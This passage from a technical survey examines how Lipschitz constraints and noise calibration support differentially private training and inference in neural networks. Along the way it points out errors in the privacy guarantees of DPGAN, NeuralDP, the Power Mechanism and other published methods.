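A separate problem is that the noise multiplier σ is too small for the stated privacy guarantee. Xie and colleagues set it to 2q√(n ln(1/δ))/ε, where q is the chance that a batch includes a given record, n is the number of critic steps per generator step, and δ is now the privacy parameter. For their MNIST settings and ε = 0.96, this gives σ of about 0.017. A given image has about a 0.5% chance of entering one of the five batches, which is about 500 times the stated δ of 0.00001. If it does, its gradient can be almost 60 times as long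 as the noise's standard deviation, so an observer could easily detect it. The formula also covers only one generator step, but training took 500,000.

In *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images*, Schwabedal, Michel and Riontino (2020) complained that Xie and colleagues did not explain how the noise scales with c and had left the algorithm out of their public code. The algorithm published by Xie and colleagues does give the scaling, but their experimental settings include no value for c. Schwabedal and colleagues also found mistakes in other private GANs. One program divided the noise by an extra factor of √64 = 8. Another method clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, which was harmless only because its batches held a single record.

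Later software named DPGAN does not use the original method's bound on the network. The version in synthcity, a library for generating artificial data, trains the critic with DP-SGD and clips gradients to length 2 by default. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) also describes DPGAN as clipping gradients. Clipping removes the need for a correct formula for the gradient bound, but not the risk of programming errors. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) tested six private data generators and found privacy violations in most of them, including a private Wasserstein GAN.

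### Protecting only what the generator receives

Only the generator needs to be private, because the trainer can discard the critic after training. *GS-WGAN* (Chen, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) therefore trains the critic on the real images without noise and protects only the gradient that the critic passes to the generator.

Let the generator, with weights θ, turn random numbers z into an image x = G(z), and let the critic D give this image a score. The generator's loss is −D(x), and by the chain rule its gradient with respect to θ is

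−(gradient of D with respect to x) × (derivative of x with respect to θ).

The derivative on the right involves only the generator and z, so computing it requires no private data. The private data enter only through the critic's input gradient, the gradient of D with respect to x. GS-WGAN clips this gradient, adds noise, and then multiplies the result by the derivative of the image.

For example, let the critic be D(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and let the generator produce the two-pixel image (θ, 2θ). The gradient from the critic to the generator is −(0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so a clipping threshold of 1 leaves it unchanged. Training adds noise to these two numbers, however many weights the generator or the critic has. The derivative of the image with respect to θ is (1, 2), so without noise the generator's gradient is −(0.6 + 1.6) = −2.2.

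If the critic is 1-Lipschitz, its input gradient has length at most 1, whatever its weights. This gives a privacy bound without limiting how far one record can move the weights. One record might change the critic enough to reverse the gradient at a given image, from v to −v, so the sensitivity is 2 under either definition of neighbouring datasets.

The critic is only approximately 1-Lipschitz in practice, because GS-WGAN uses the gradient penalty from *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, which encourages a slope of 1 at sampled points but does not enforce it. If the slope at some generated image were 5, the sensitivity could be 10 instead of 2, and the noise would be too small. Chen and colleagues therefore clip gradients to length 1. With a standard GAN loss, they measured parameter gradients with an average length of about 12, so clipping these to a length near 1 would remove most of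 their length. The penalty keeps input gradients close to length 1, so clipping them changes little. A critic with guaranteed 1-Lipschitz layers would make clipping unnecessary.

### The cost of using one critic

In DP-SGD, each record contributes one gradient to a sum, so a larger batch reduces each record's effect on the average. In GS-WGAN, every gradient in a batch comes from the same critic, and one record could change them all. For a batch of B generated images, the combined sensitivity is 2√B, or 16 for 64 images.

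Chen and colleagues divided the 60,000 training images into 1,000 sets of 60 and trained a separate critic on each. Each generator step used one critic chosen at random, so a given image could affect only about one step in 1,000. They trained the generator for 20,000 steps with a noise standard deviation of 1.07 per pixel. For an image of 784 pixels, the noise vector is about 30 times as long as the gradient it is added to, so the generator has to learn from the average of many noisy gradients.

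The main comparison used ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001. Chen and colleagues trained small fully connected classifiers on generated images and tested them on real ones. The table gives the percentage of real images that each classifier labeled correctly.

| Training images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 98 | 88 |
| GAN without privacy | 84 | 77 |
| GS-WGAN | 79 | 65 |
| GAN trained by DP-SGD | 60 | 50 |

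Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Privacy lowered GS-WGAN's result on MNIST by only 5 percentage points, although an ε of 10 is a weak guarantee. Chen and colleagues also tried a federated version, in which each device trains its own critic and sends back only gradients for images. This version used 0.15 megabytes of communication per generator step, compared with about 39 for an earlier federated GAN. But its ε was about 600, which gives practically no formal protection.

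GS-WGAN's advantage over DP-SGD did not last. *DPImageBench* evaluated the methods under a common setup. Classifiers trained on GS-WGAN's images reached 77.8% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 10, compared with 94.5% for a GAN trained by DP-SGD and 98.0% for a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. These figures use the classifier that did best on the real test images, so they are somewhat too high for every method. On CIFAR-10, GS-WGAN scored 20.4% and the DP-SGD GAN 32.1%. The benchmark does not isolate the cause, but one possible reason is that larger batches can reduce DP-SGD's noise but raise GS-WGAN's privacy loss.

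Some later work applied the threshold of 1 to the wrong gradient. *CTAB-GAN+* (2022), which generates tables of data, trains its critic by DP-SGD and argues that the gradient penalty makes 1 the optimal clipping threshold. *DTGAN* (2021) uses the same argument to set DP-SGD's threshold. But the penalty controls the critic's input gradient, while DP-SGD on the critic clips its parameter gradient, which can be far longer even when the critic is 1-Lipschitz. Clipping still protects privacy, but the Wasserstein argument doesn't justify a threshold of 1, which could severely distort the parameter gradient.

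### Activations with a limited range

Limiting each unit's output makes long parameter gradients less likely. Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues (2020), in *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, measured the outputs of the first layer of an MNIST network during training. With ReLU, the outputs grew about three times as large under DP-SGD as in ordinary training. Larger outputs from one layer lengthen the next layer's parameter gradient, so clipping removes more of it.

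Papernot and colleagues replaced ReLU with a tempered sigmoid,

φ(x) = s/(1 + e^(−Tx)) − o.

The output of a tempered sigmoid lies between −o and s − o. The scale s sets the width of this range, the inverse temperature T sets how quickly the function rises across it, and the offset o shifts it. With s = 2, T = 2 and o = 1, the function is tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. In private training with tanh, the first layer's outputs stayed about as large as those of the ordinary ReLU network.

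Papernot and colleagues' mathematical argument covers only a single linear layer with a logistic loss. If the layer's input is z and the loss multiplies the layer's scores by T, the parameter gradient for two classes has length at most T‖z‖. For k classes, they give a limit of √k · T‖z‖. A limit of √2 · T‖z‖ also holds, because the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities has length at most √2. The last hidden layer of their MNIST network has 32 units, so with tanh, ‖z‖ is at most √32. For T = 1, the √2 limit then bounds the length of the output weights' gradient by 8, ignoring biases.

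The gradients of the layers below have no such limit, because large weights above them can make those gradients arbitrarily long. In the network w₂ tanh(w₁x), the derivative with respect to w₁ contains the factor w₂x, which can still grow without limit. Papernot and colleagues therefore relied on DP-SGD's clipping and its usual privacy analysis for the guarantee. Their activations reduce how much clipping distorts the gradients.

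They tuned the ReLU and tanh networks separately and compared them at the same privacy level, with δ = 0.00001. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ε | Private, ReLU | Private, tanh | Not private, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.93 | 96.6 | 98.1 | 99.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.7 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.53 | 61.6 | 66.2 | 76.6 |

These were the best published private results on the three datasets in 2020. On CIFAR-10, tanh closed almost a third of the gap between private and ordinary training. Tanh was also easy to adopt, since it needed no new privacy proof and added no settings to tune.

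### Computing sensitivity automatically

One way to avoid mistakes like DPGAN's is to leave the derivation to software. Training software already uses automatic differentiation, which records each operation in a computation and applies the chain rule to find exact derivatives. In 2021, two overlapping groups of researchers extended this to sensitivity. *Sensitivity analysis in differentially private machine learning using hybrid automatic differentiation* (Ziller, Usynin and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that builds a formula for the length of the gradient before processing any data. The user states the permitted range of each input and weight, and the system searches for the formula's largest value within those ranges.

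The ranges matter because many simple functions have no overall bound on their slope. *An automatic differentiation system for the age of differential privacy* (Usynin, Ziller and colleagues, 2021) gives the example q(x) = x², whose slope is at most 20 if x lies between 0 and 10 but has no limit over all numbers. The user must choose the range without looking at the records, since a range taken from the data could reveal an extreme value. The system then clips any value outside the range.

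Both papers use the largest slope of a query as its sensitivity, but sensitivity also depends on how far apart two records can be. If records range from 0 to 10, the slope of x² never exceeds 20, yet replacing 0 with 10 changes x² by 100. A safe upper limit on the sensitivity is the largest slope times the largest distance between two permitted records, here 20 × 10 = 200.

Ziller and colleagues' own example shows how much this can matter. Their query multiplies a person's age a by their weight w and divides by the square of their height h. The system finds that the gradient has length

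√(w² + a² + 4a²w²/h²) / h².

Suppose ages run from 18 to 100 years, weights from 40 to 200 kilograms and heights from 1.4 to 2.1 metres. The largest gradient is then about 14,600 and the true sensitivity is about 10,000, so noise based on the gradient is enough. With heights in centimetres, the largest gradient is about 0.0185 and the true sensitivity is about 1.0, so the same method would add less than a fiftieth of the noise required.

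This problem does not arise when the system bounds a network's parameter gradient for training, because the largest length of one record's gradient is exactly the limit that DP-SGD needs under the add-or-remove definition. Ziller and colleagues propose computing this limit once, before training, and then clipping or rescaling the weights to keep each one within its stated range. The bound then holds at every step, so gradient clipping is unnecessary. DPGAN uses the same idea, but here software derives the bound. Ziller and colleagues warn that restricting the weights can also bias training or hold it back.

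### Where the search becomes too hard

Interval bound propagation is a simple way to bound a long computation. It carries a range of possible values through one operation at a time, which is fast but doesn't track how quantities are related. For example, the slope of the logistic sigmoid is s(1 − s), where s is its output. If s and 1 − s are each known only to lie between 0 and 1, the method bounds their product by 1. The true maximum is 1/4, because s and 1 − s sum to 1. In a chain of four such layers, this error alone can make the bound 256 times too large.

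Tritium, a system by Usynin and colleagues, instead searches for the maximum of the whole formula at once. On a small network with four linear layers, sigmoid activations, and all inputs and weights between 0 and 1, Tritium gave a sensitivity bound of 0.99929, while interval propagation gave 22,175. The search took 0.9 seconds, plus about 3 seconds to compile the program, compared with 0.1 seconds for interval propagation.

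The lower figure is safe only if the search has found the true maximum. A search that stops at a lower peak underestimates the sensitivity, just as unfinished power iteration underestimates a spectral norm. Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this problem for networks in general. When Tritium cannot find the true bound, it issues a warning and switches to an approximation that has no guarantee and therefore cannot support a privacy proof.

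Ziller and colleagues' system was also slow to compile. It handled each number separately, and its compilation time grew with the square of the number of weights. They estimated that compiling a network with 2.5 million weights, small even in 2021, would take about 60 hours on one processor core. Tritium works with whole arrays of numbers, and in tests its compilation time did not depend on the number of weights. This removed the delay, but finding the maximum remained as hard as before. Neither paper reports the accuracy of a network trained with these bounds.

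Usynin and colleagues suggested building models from layers with Lipschitz constants known in advance, which would avoid the search. Béthune and colleagues cite both systems as earlier work on computing sensitivity automatically. Their Clipless DP-SGD also carries bounds through the network one layer at a time, but it constrains the layers to keep the bounds small.

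## Adding noise to the output of a bounded network

When the private data are the input to a network with fixed weights, the network's Lipschitz constant limits how much a change in the data can change the output. Multiplying the constant by the largest distance between two permitted inputs gives a bound on that change. The owner of the data can run the network, add noise to the output in proportion to the bound, and publish the result without computing or clipping any gradients.

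### Noise as a defence against altered images

The best-known system of this kind uses differential privacy to make a classifier robust to adversarial examples rather than to protect anyone's privacy. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated an image as a database whose records are its pixels. Differential privacy then means that a small change to the image can only slightly change the probability of any output, which is close to what robustness requires.

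Their system, PixelDP, has three stages:

1. The first part of the network, usually one convolutional layer, has a known Lipschitz constant Δ, normally at most 1.
2. A noise layer adds an independent normal draw to each output of the first part. The standard deviation is √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δr/ε, where r is the size of the change to guard against.
3. The remaining layers turn the noisy values into a score between 0 and 1 for each class.

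The whole computation is (ε, δ)-differentially private for any two images at most r apart. The third stage is post-processing, so its layers can have any Lipschitz constant. PixelDP therefore avoids the product of layer norms that makes bounds on deep networks loose. The only structural requirement is that no connection bypasses the noise layer.

PixelDP picks the class with the highest average score over many draws of the noise. If a class has average score s for one image, its average for any image within distance r lies between (s − δ)/e^ε and e^ε·s + δ. Lecuyer and colleagues trained their networks with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Suppose the best class averages 0.60 and the runner-up 0.05. After any change of size up to r, the best class still averages at least 0.202 and the runner-up at most 0.186, so the answer stays the same. If the best class had averaged 0.55, its lower bound would have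 been below 0.186, and the bounds would not have guaranteed the same answer.

A δ of 0.05 would be unacceptable for privacy, since it allows a mechanism to publish one record in twenty. It does little harm here because no score exceeds 1, so an event with probability 0.05 can shift an average score by at most 0.05.

The constraint on the first part matters most during training. The noise has a fixed size, so without a constraint, training could make it negligible by multiplying the first layer's weights by 100. For Euclidean distance, Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by applying the orthogonalising step from *Parseval Networks* after every update. That step only brings the layer's norm close to 1, so a sound certificate should use a guaranteed upper bound on the actual norm.

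For ImageNet, they trained a small autoencoder, a network that reproduces its own input, with the noise added after its first convolution. They then placed it in front of Inception-v3, an existing classifier, and adjusted the classifier for 20,000 steps rather than retraining it from scratch. The table gives percent accuracy on unaltered images for networks built to resist changes of two sizes.

| Dataset | No noise | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
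|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.5 | 68.3 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6 | 62.4 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 87.0 | 70.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.3 | 93.1 | 79.6 |
| MNIST | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.2 |

On ImageNet, the PixelDP network built for r = 0.3 had a certified accuracy of 40% for changes up to 0.2. LipNeXt, the 1-Lipschitz network from 2026, had a certified accuracy of 41.2% for changes up to 0.14. But LipNeXt needs only one pass through the network, while PixelDP has to estimate its average scores from repeated runs. A PixelDP certificate typically took about 300 runs, which raised the time for a CIFAR-10 image from 0.01 seconds to 0.42, and it holds with high probability rather than certainty.

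PixelDP's guarantee covers changes to the image being classified. It does not protect the people whose images trained the network, and the weights may still memorise those images. Lecuyer and colleagues also point out that the averaged scores are not differentially private even for the classified image, since averaging removes most of the noise. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) combines training-data privacy with robustness by deriving a robustness bound from the noise that protects the training data.

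### Learning a private statistic

A network can also take a whole dataset as its input. According to Béthune and colleagues, Shavit and Gjura used a Lipschitz network as a general approximator for functions of bounded sensitivity in an unpublished 2019 report. Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues write in *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release* (2023) that the aim was to learn private mechanisms for summary statistics such as the median.

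The median is a natural candidate because changing one record hardly moves it in most datasets but can move it a long way in a few. If 51 values are 0 and 50 are 1, the median is 0, but changing a single 0 to a 1 makes it 1. The median's sensitivity is therefore as large as the whole range. The output of a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot change this much when one record changes. If the network matches the median on typical datasets, it has to return intermediate values on unusual ones, as a Lipschitz extension does. Training finds these values, so an analyst does not have to design the extension. Training on invented datasets would also keep real people's data out of the weights.

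Singh and colleagues say that the learned mechanisms lack a privacy guarantee. They do not explain why, but they trace the networks to the method of Gouk and colleagues, which can underestimate the spectral norm.

### Which distance to use

A network that takes a whole dataset as input also needs a suitable measure of distance. Suppose each of n records lies in a ball of radius R, and the network first averages them. If the records are stacked into one long vector, their mean is this vector multiplied by the matrix (1/n)[I I … I], which has spectral norm 1/√n. Replacing one record moves the stacked vector by at most 2R, so the Lipschitz constant gives a sensitivity bound of 2R/√n.

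A direct calculation gives a much smaller bound than the spectral norm does. Replacing one record changes the sum by at most 2R, so it changes the mean by at most 2R/n. With n = 100 and R = 1, the spectral norm gives a bound of 0.2, while the direct calculation gives 0.02. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the classical formula then requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.94 or 0.194, respectively, in each coordinate. Because the records have length at most 1, only the smaller amount leaves a usable answer. With 10,000 records, the bound from the spectral norm would be 100 times too large.

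The spectral norm is pessimistic here because it covers every possible change to the stacked vector, whereas neighbouring datasets differ in only one record. The worst case shifts all n records by the same vector v, which moves the mean by ‖v‖ and the stacked vector by √n‖v‖, a ratio of 1/√n.

A better distance adds up the changes to the separate records:

‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + … + ‖xₙ − xₙ′‖.

Replacing one record still moves the dataset a distance of at most 2R, but shifting every record by v now moves it n‖v‖. Under this distance, the mean has Lipschitz constant 1/n, and the sensitivity bound becomes 2R/n, as it should. If the first layer multiplies each record by its own block of weights and adds the results, its Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among the blocks. Later layers can use ordinary Euclidean distance again.

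When each record is a single number, each block is one column of the matrix, and the constant is the length of the longest column. Lecuyer and colleagues use this formula for attacks that limit the sum of the changes to all pixels. For attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, they had only loose bounds, such as the spectral norm times the square root of the number of inputs. PixelDP's accuracy against these attacks on CIFAR-10 fell to zero when each pixel could change by 0.06. A network trained on attacked images kept 22% accuracy, though it had no guarantee.

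### One person's record

Averaging makes the noise tolerable because each record's share of the mean shrinks as the dataset grows. But many services receive one record at a time. For example, a phone might encode a photograph of its owner's face and send the encoding to a server that estimates the owner's age.

Suppose the encoder is 1-Lipschitz and its inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Two inputs can be up to 2 apart, so their encodings differ by at most 2. Ordinary differential privacy with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 19.4 in each coordinate. With this much noise, a server trying to tell two opposite inputs apart from a noisy encoding would succeed about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The exact calibration of Balle and Wang reduces the standard deviation only to about 14.

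A better encoder could not solve this problem, because the privacy definition rules out accurate answers about one person. With ε = 0.5, the server's chance of answering "over 40" for one person can be at most 1.65 times its chance for anyone else, ignoring δ. If half the users are over 40, the server can be right at most about 62% of the time. Singh and colleagues also note that ordinary differential privacy treats any two people's inputs as neighbours, however different they are. A server can still learn about a population from many noisy encodings, since the errors average out, but this does not help it make a prediction about one user.

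### NeuralDP

In *NeuralDP*, Knolle, Makowski and colleagues (2021) report that adding noise to individual encodings could work very well in training. They constrain one layer inside the network with spectral normalisation, orthogonal weights and sorting activations, and add Gaussian noise to its outputs. They treat everything computed afterwards, including the weight updates, as post-processing.

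With ε = 1 on MNIST, NeuralDP reached 98.6% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for DP-SGD and 99.1% without privacy. On chest X-rays of children, with ε = 6 and the network's pretrained layers held fixed, it reached 89.9%, and DP-SGD reached 82.5%.

The first of two faults in the privacy guarantee is that the noise doesn't account for the largest distance between two inputs. Knolle and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to the layer's Lipschitz constant times the noise multiplier, and they state no limit on that distance. An MNIST image has 784 pixels between 0 and 1, so two images can be √784 = 28 apart. If the constrained layer comes first, the noise could therefore be 28 times too small. Their best results came from placing the constrained layer in the middle of the network, where its inputs come from layers without a Lipschitz constraint.

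Second, the weight updates are not post-processing of the noisy output. If the layer computes Wx and adds noise, the gradient for W is hxᵀ, where h is the gradient arriving from the layers above. The noise affects h, but x is still the layer's exact input. Each row of the gradient is a multiple of x, so an update on a single record would add a scaled copy of that input to the weights. The layers below the noise also use the original data in their gradients. Post-processing covers only the layers above the noise, and only if the labels are public. The accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how NeuralDP compares with DP-SGD at the same level of privacy.

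### Protecting only nearby inputs

If the server has to learn something about one person, the privacy definition must allow it to tell very different people apart. Metric differential privacy, which Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proposed in 2013, lets the protection weaken as the distance between two inputs grows. Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2015), in *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, wrote a version of it as a Lipschitz condition. A mechanism M is ε-Lipschitz private if, for all inputs x and x′ and every set S of outcomes,

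|ln Pr[M(x) ∈ S] − ln Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]| ≤ ε‖x − x′‖.

Here ε bounds the privacy loss per unit of distance between inputs. For inputs at most α apart, the mechanism satisfies ordinary differential privacy with parameter αε. As with ordinary differential privacy, post-processing the output preserves the guarantee.

For example, a phone can report its location with ε = 0.5 per kilometre by adding a random displacement v whose density is proportional to e^(−0.5‖v‖), which moves the reported point by 4 kilometres on average. The probability of any given report then differs by a factor of at most 1.65 between two places 1 kilometre apart, and by a factor of up to 148 between places 10 kilometres apart. A weather service can therefore learn roughly where the user is without learning the street.

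The same noise works for a network. If the network has Lipschitz constant L and the noise has density proportional to e^(−ε‖v‖), the noisy output is εL-Lipschitz private. The inputs don't have to be bounded, because the guarantee depends on the distance between them. Under a definition like this, it would be correct to set the noise for a network with fixed weights from the Lipschitz constant alone, as Knolle and colleagues did.

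Koufogiannis and colleagues also proved that, for publishing a single number under Lipschitz privacy, Laplace noise has the smallest mean squared error, 2/ε², of any noise added independently of the input. Under ordinary differential privacy, noise with a staircase-shaped density does better, but its density has jumps, so it is not Lipschitz private for any ε. Gaussian noise is not Lipschitz private either, because the slope of its log density grows without limit. Using it requires a version of the definition with a δ and a fixed radius.

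Suppose the phone's encoder has to hide only differences of up to 0.1 between photographs. With the earlier ε and δ, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.97, a twentieth of the previous amount, is enough. The server can now tell two opposite inputs apart about 85% of the time. This improvement comes entirely from the weaker privacy guarantee, under which the server may be able to see anything about the user that corresponds to a large distance between inputs, such as age or perhaps identity.

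The meaning of the guarantee therefore depends on how distance is measured. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values without changing whose face it shows. To account for this, Singh and colleagues pass each image through a separate network that places similar images close together, and measure the distance between that network's outputs.

### Testing the slope around one input

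Singh and colleagues also replaced the global Lipschitz constant with a local one, the largest slope within a small region around the user's input. An ordinary encoder may be very steep for strange inputs that no user will ever send, and with a global constant, those inputs increase the noise added to every user's output.

The phone cannot simply set the noise from the local constant, because the amount of noise would then reveal something about the input. Propose-test-release, a method that Dwork and Lei introduced in 2009, deals with this by fixing the noise in advance and testing privately whether it is enough. In the version of Singh and colleagues, R is the distance within which inputs should be hard to tell apart:

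1. Propose a bound B on the local constant without looking at the user's input. They take the mean of the local constants on the training data and add three standard deviations.
2. Find the largest radius around the input within which the encoder's Lipschitz constant is at most B, and halve it. If the bound fails even within R, use 0 instead.
3. Add Laplace noise of scale R/ε to this number.
4. If the noisy number is at most ln(1/δ) · R/ε, send nothing. Otherwise, send the encoding with Laplace noise of scale B/ε.

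Jha and Raskhodnikova warned that a refusal can itself leak private information. Here the decision whether to refuse depends on a noisy number, so a refusal reveals little. If the proposed bound is false, the phone still sends an encoding with probability δ/2. Singh and colleagues prove a guarantee of (2ε, δ/2) for inputs within R of each other.

However, the noise in step 4 has the correct scale only when R = 1. The encoder's outputs can differ by as much as BR for two inputs at distance R, so the scale should be BR/ε. The published formula adds more noise than necessary when R is below 1 and too little when R is above 1.

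The test is also hard to pass. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the threshold is about 11.5R, so the bound B must hold out to a radius of at least 23R before the phone is likely to send anything. With ε = 10, a radius of 2.3R is enough. A smaller ε therefore requires the encoder to be smooth over a wider region, as well as more noise. Unusual inputs are the most likely to fail the test, and people whose inputs fail get no answer.

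The phone computes the Lipschitz constant with the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, which works only for ReLU networks. The computation is feasible because the encoder is small and covers only the first part of the service's network. On an ordinary processor, the whole procedure took 2 seconds for an MNIST image and 3.5 seconds for a photograph of a face. The time grew exponentially with the number of inputs to the encoder.

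Singh and colleagues compared several ways of training the encoder. The table gives the percent accuracy when three of them are combined: training it against a second network trained to reconstruct the image, using a contrastive loss, and adding noise during training.

| Dataset | Guessing | No added noise | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.0 | 92.1 | 51.4 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
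| Fashion-MNIST | 10.0 | 70.6 | 37.1 | 55.4 | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | 50.2 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

A plain encoder did worse at ε = 1, with 42.8%, 22.8% and 61.7%. Training against reconstruction lowered the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which allows less noise, but used alone it also removed information the classifier needed and reached only 32.9% on MNIST at ε = 1. These values of ε cannot be compared with those of DP-SGD, because they apply only to input differences of size R, not to the training data.

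### The Power Mechanism

*Power Mechanism* (Vepakomma and Ponkshe, 2025) applies Lipschitz privacy to encodings that a server will use for training. A client with a table of records trains a small network to encode them and sends the encodings to the server once. The server can then train any model on them, such as a neural network or a set of decision trees. The method does not protect the labels.

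The encoder is a chain of invertible steps. Let f be the probability density of records in the population, and let Jₖ be the matrix of derivatives of step k, so that |det Jₖ| measures how much the step stretches volumes. The main theorem promises ε-Lipschitz privacy if

‖∇ log f(x) − Σ ∇ log |det Jₖ|‖ ≤ ε.

The left side is the gradient, with respect to x, of the log density of the encoding. Training minimises it together with the classification loss. The client does not know f, so it estimates the density from its own records and widens the result by a confidence interval. It then sends only the encodings that meet the chosen ε.

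Vepakomma and Ponkshe compared the method with DP-Adam, a variant of DP-SGD. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of the best server model on each dataset.

| Dataset | ε | Power Mechanism | DP-Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 0.5 | 81.9 | 65.1 |
| Forest cover type | 1.0 | 85.7 | 65.4 |
| Higgs boson | 1.2 | 81.8 | 71.3 |
| Adult income | 1.0 | 81.8 | 76.1 |
| Adult income | 3.0 | 82.8 | 82.4 |

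The method needed less than a tenth of DP-Adam's computation to reach 65% accuracy on the forest data at ε = 0.5, and most of the method's computation ran on the server.

But the theorem bounds the wrong probability. Lipschitz privacy compares the chances of an outcome given two different inputs, whereas the density in the theorem describes how common an encoding is in the whole population. Suppose the records are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the encoder returns each record unchanged. The gradients of log f and log |det J| are then both zero, so the condition holds with ε = 0, which should mean perfect privacy, even though the client has sent the server every record.

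The theorem also requires no randomness. Anyone who knows an invertible encoder can run it backwards and recover the records exactly, and Vepakomma and Ponkshe do not treat the client's encoder as secret. The table's ε values therefore do not describe the same protection as DP-Adam's, and the higher accuracies are not evidence of a better trade-off.

### The effect of a training record

In all these methods, the private data are inputs to the network. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (Cheng, Kim and Park, 2026) considers whether a Lipschitz constant could protect training images when a diffusion model generates new ones. Such a model repeatedly applies a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image, and many samplers add fresh Gaussian noise at every step. That noise could also protect privacy if there were a known bound on how much one training image can change the denoiser's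 output.

In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues let s and s′ be 1-Lipschitz denoisers trained on neighbouring datasets. For any inputs x and x′, the triangle inequality gives

‖s(x) − s′(x)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖s(x′) − s′(x)‖.

They observe that the first term on the right can be as large as 2M when inputs have length at most M, even if the last term is tiny. Noise proportional to 2M would cover the entire range of inputs and destroy the denoiser's signal, so they conclude that the approach is unusable in practice.

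The inequality does not establish a bound of 2M. If x′ = x, the first term is zero and the last term is the original unknown, which can be any size, as in the earlier example of x and x + 1000.

If both denoisers must return zero for a zero input, neither output can be longer than its input, so a bound of 2M holds. But this bound does not shrink as the training set grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If they lie between −1 and 1, M is about 55 and the bound is about 111, whether the training set has 50 images or 50,000.

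Cheng and colleagues instead replace the neural denoiser with a weighted average of the training images. They clip each image's weighted contribution to a length of at most C, so adding or removing one image changes the average by at most 2C/n. With C = 1 and 50,000 images, this bound is 0.00004.

Even so, the privacy loss adds up over many steps. When every step used the whole dataset, producing a single recognisable image required an ε of about 200, and at ε = 1 the result looked like pure noise. Cheng and colleagues therefore draw a small random set of training images once for each output. They use this set for the early steps, then switch to a neural denoiser trained on public images.

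For 50,000 generated CIFAR-10 images, this gave an FID of 27.1 with a certified ε of at most 11.38. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. A diffusion model trained with differential privacy had reached an FID of 8.4 at ε = 10. The certificate covers only the sampler that uses the clipped average. Cheng and colleagues leave open how to bound the effect of one training image on a neural denoiser.

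## Private training without gradient clipping

Clipless DP-SGD, which Béthune and colleagues presented at ICLR 2024, limits how much a training record can affect each training step. Like DP-SGD, it adds Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step. DP-SGD limits each record's gradient by shortening any that are too long. Clipless DP-SGD instead constrains the network so that no permitted record can produce a gradient longer than a limit the trainer calculates from the weights.

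DPGAN and the automatic systems of 2021 had the same aim. The calculation is much simpler when every layer has a known Lipschitz constant, because it only requires multiplying a few numbers per layer.

### What the method requires

The loss must be Lipschitz in the network's outputs, with a known constant L that holds for every label. A classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. This gradient is longest when the network gives all the probability to one wrong class. Its entries are then 1, −1 and zeros, and its length is √2, so L = √2.

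Every input must have length at most X₀, which the trainer has to choose without looking at the private records. If the data have no natural limit, the trainer can set one and shorten any longer input. The accompanying software, Algue-Rythme's *LipDP*, has an input layer that shortens these inputs.

The last requirement is to project the weights after every update onto a set in which each layer's Lipschitz constant has a known upper bound. The projection uses only weights that already contain the noise, so it is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

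Limiting the whole network's Lipschitz constant does not bound the derivatives with respect to its weights. For example, the network ŷ = w₂w₁x with w₁ = 1000 and w₂ = 0.001 returns its input unchanged, so it is 1-Lipschitz, but its derivative with respect to w₂ is 1000x. Limiting each weight to an absolute value of at most 1 rules out this network and ensures that neither derivative is larger in magnitude than the input.

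### From input bounds to parameter bounds

Suppose that, for one record, a dense layer receives the vector a and computes z = Wa. Let h be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is hᵢaⱼ, so the squared length of the layer's gradient is the sum of the hᵢ² times the sum of the aⱼ². This gives the formula behind ghost clipping:

‖gradient for W‖ = ‖h‖ · ‖a‖.

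Lipschitz constants limit both factors. The layers below turn the record x into a. If a layer has constant l and returns zero for a zero input, its output is at most l times as long as its input, so ‖a‖ is at most X₀ times the product of the constants below. The layers above turn z into the logits. Passing a gradient back through a layer with constant l lengthens it by a factor of at most l, so ‖h‖ is at most L times the product of the constants above. For layer d, with constants l₁, …, l_D for the D layers, this gives

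‖gradient for W_d‖ ≤ L · X₀ · (product of lₖ over all k ≠ d).

The layer's own constant does not appear in its bound, because a dense layer's response to its weights depends only on a.

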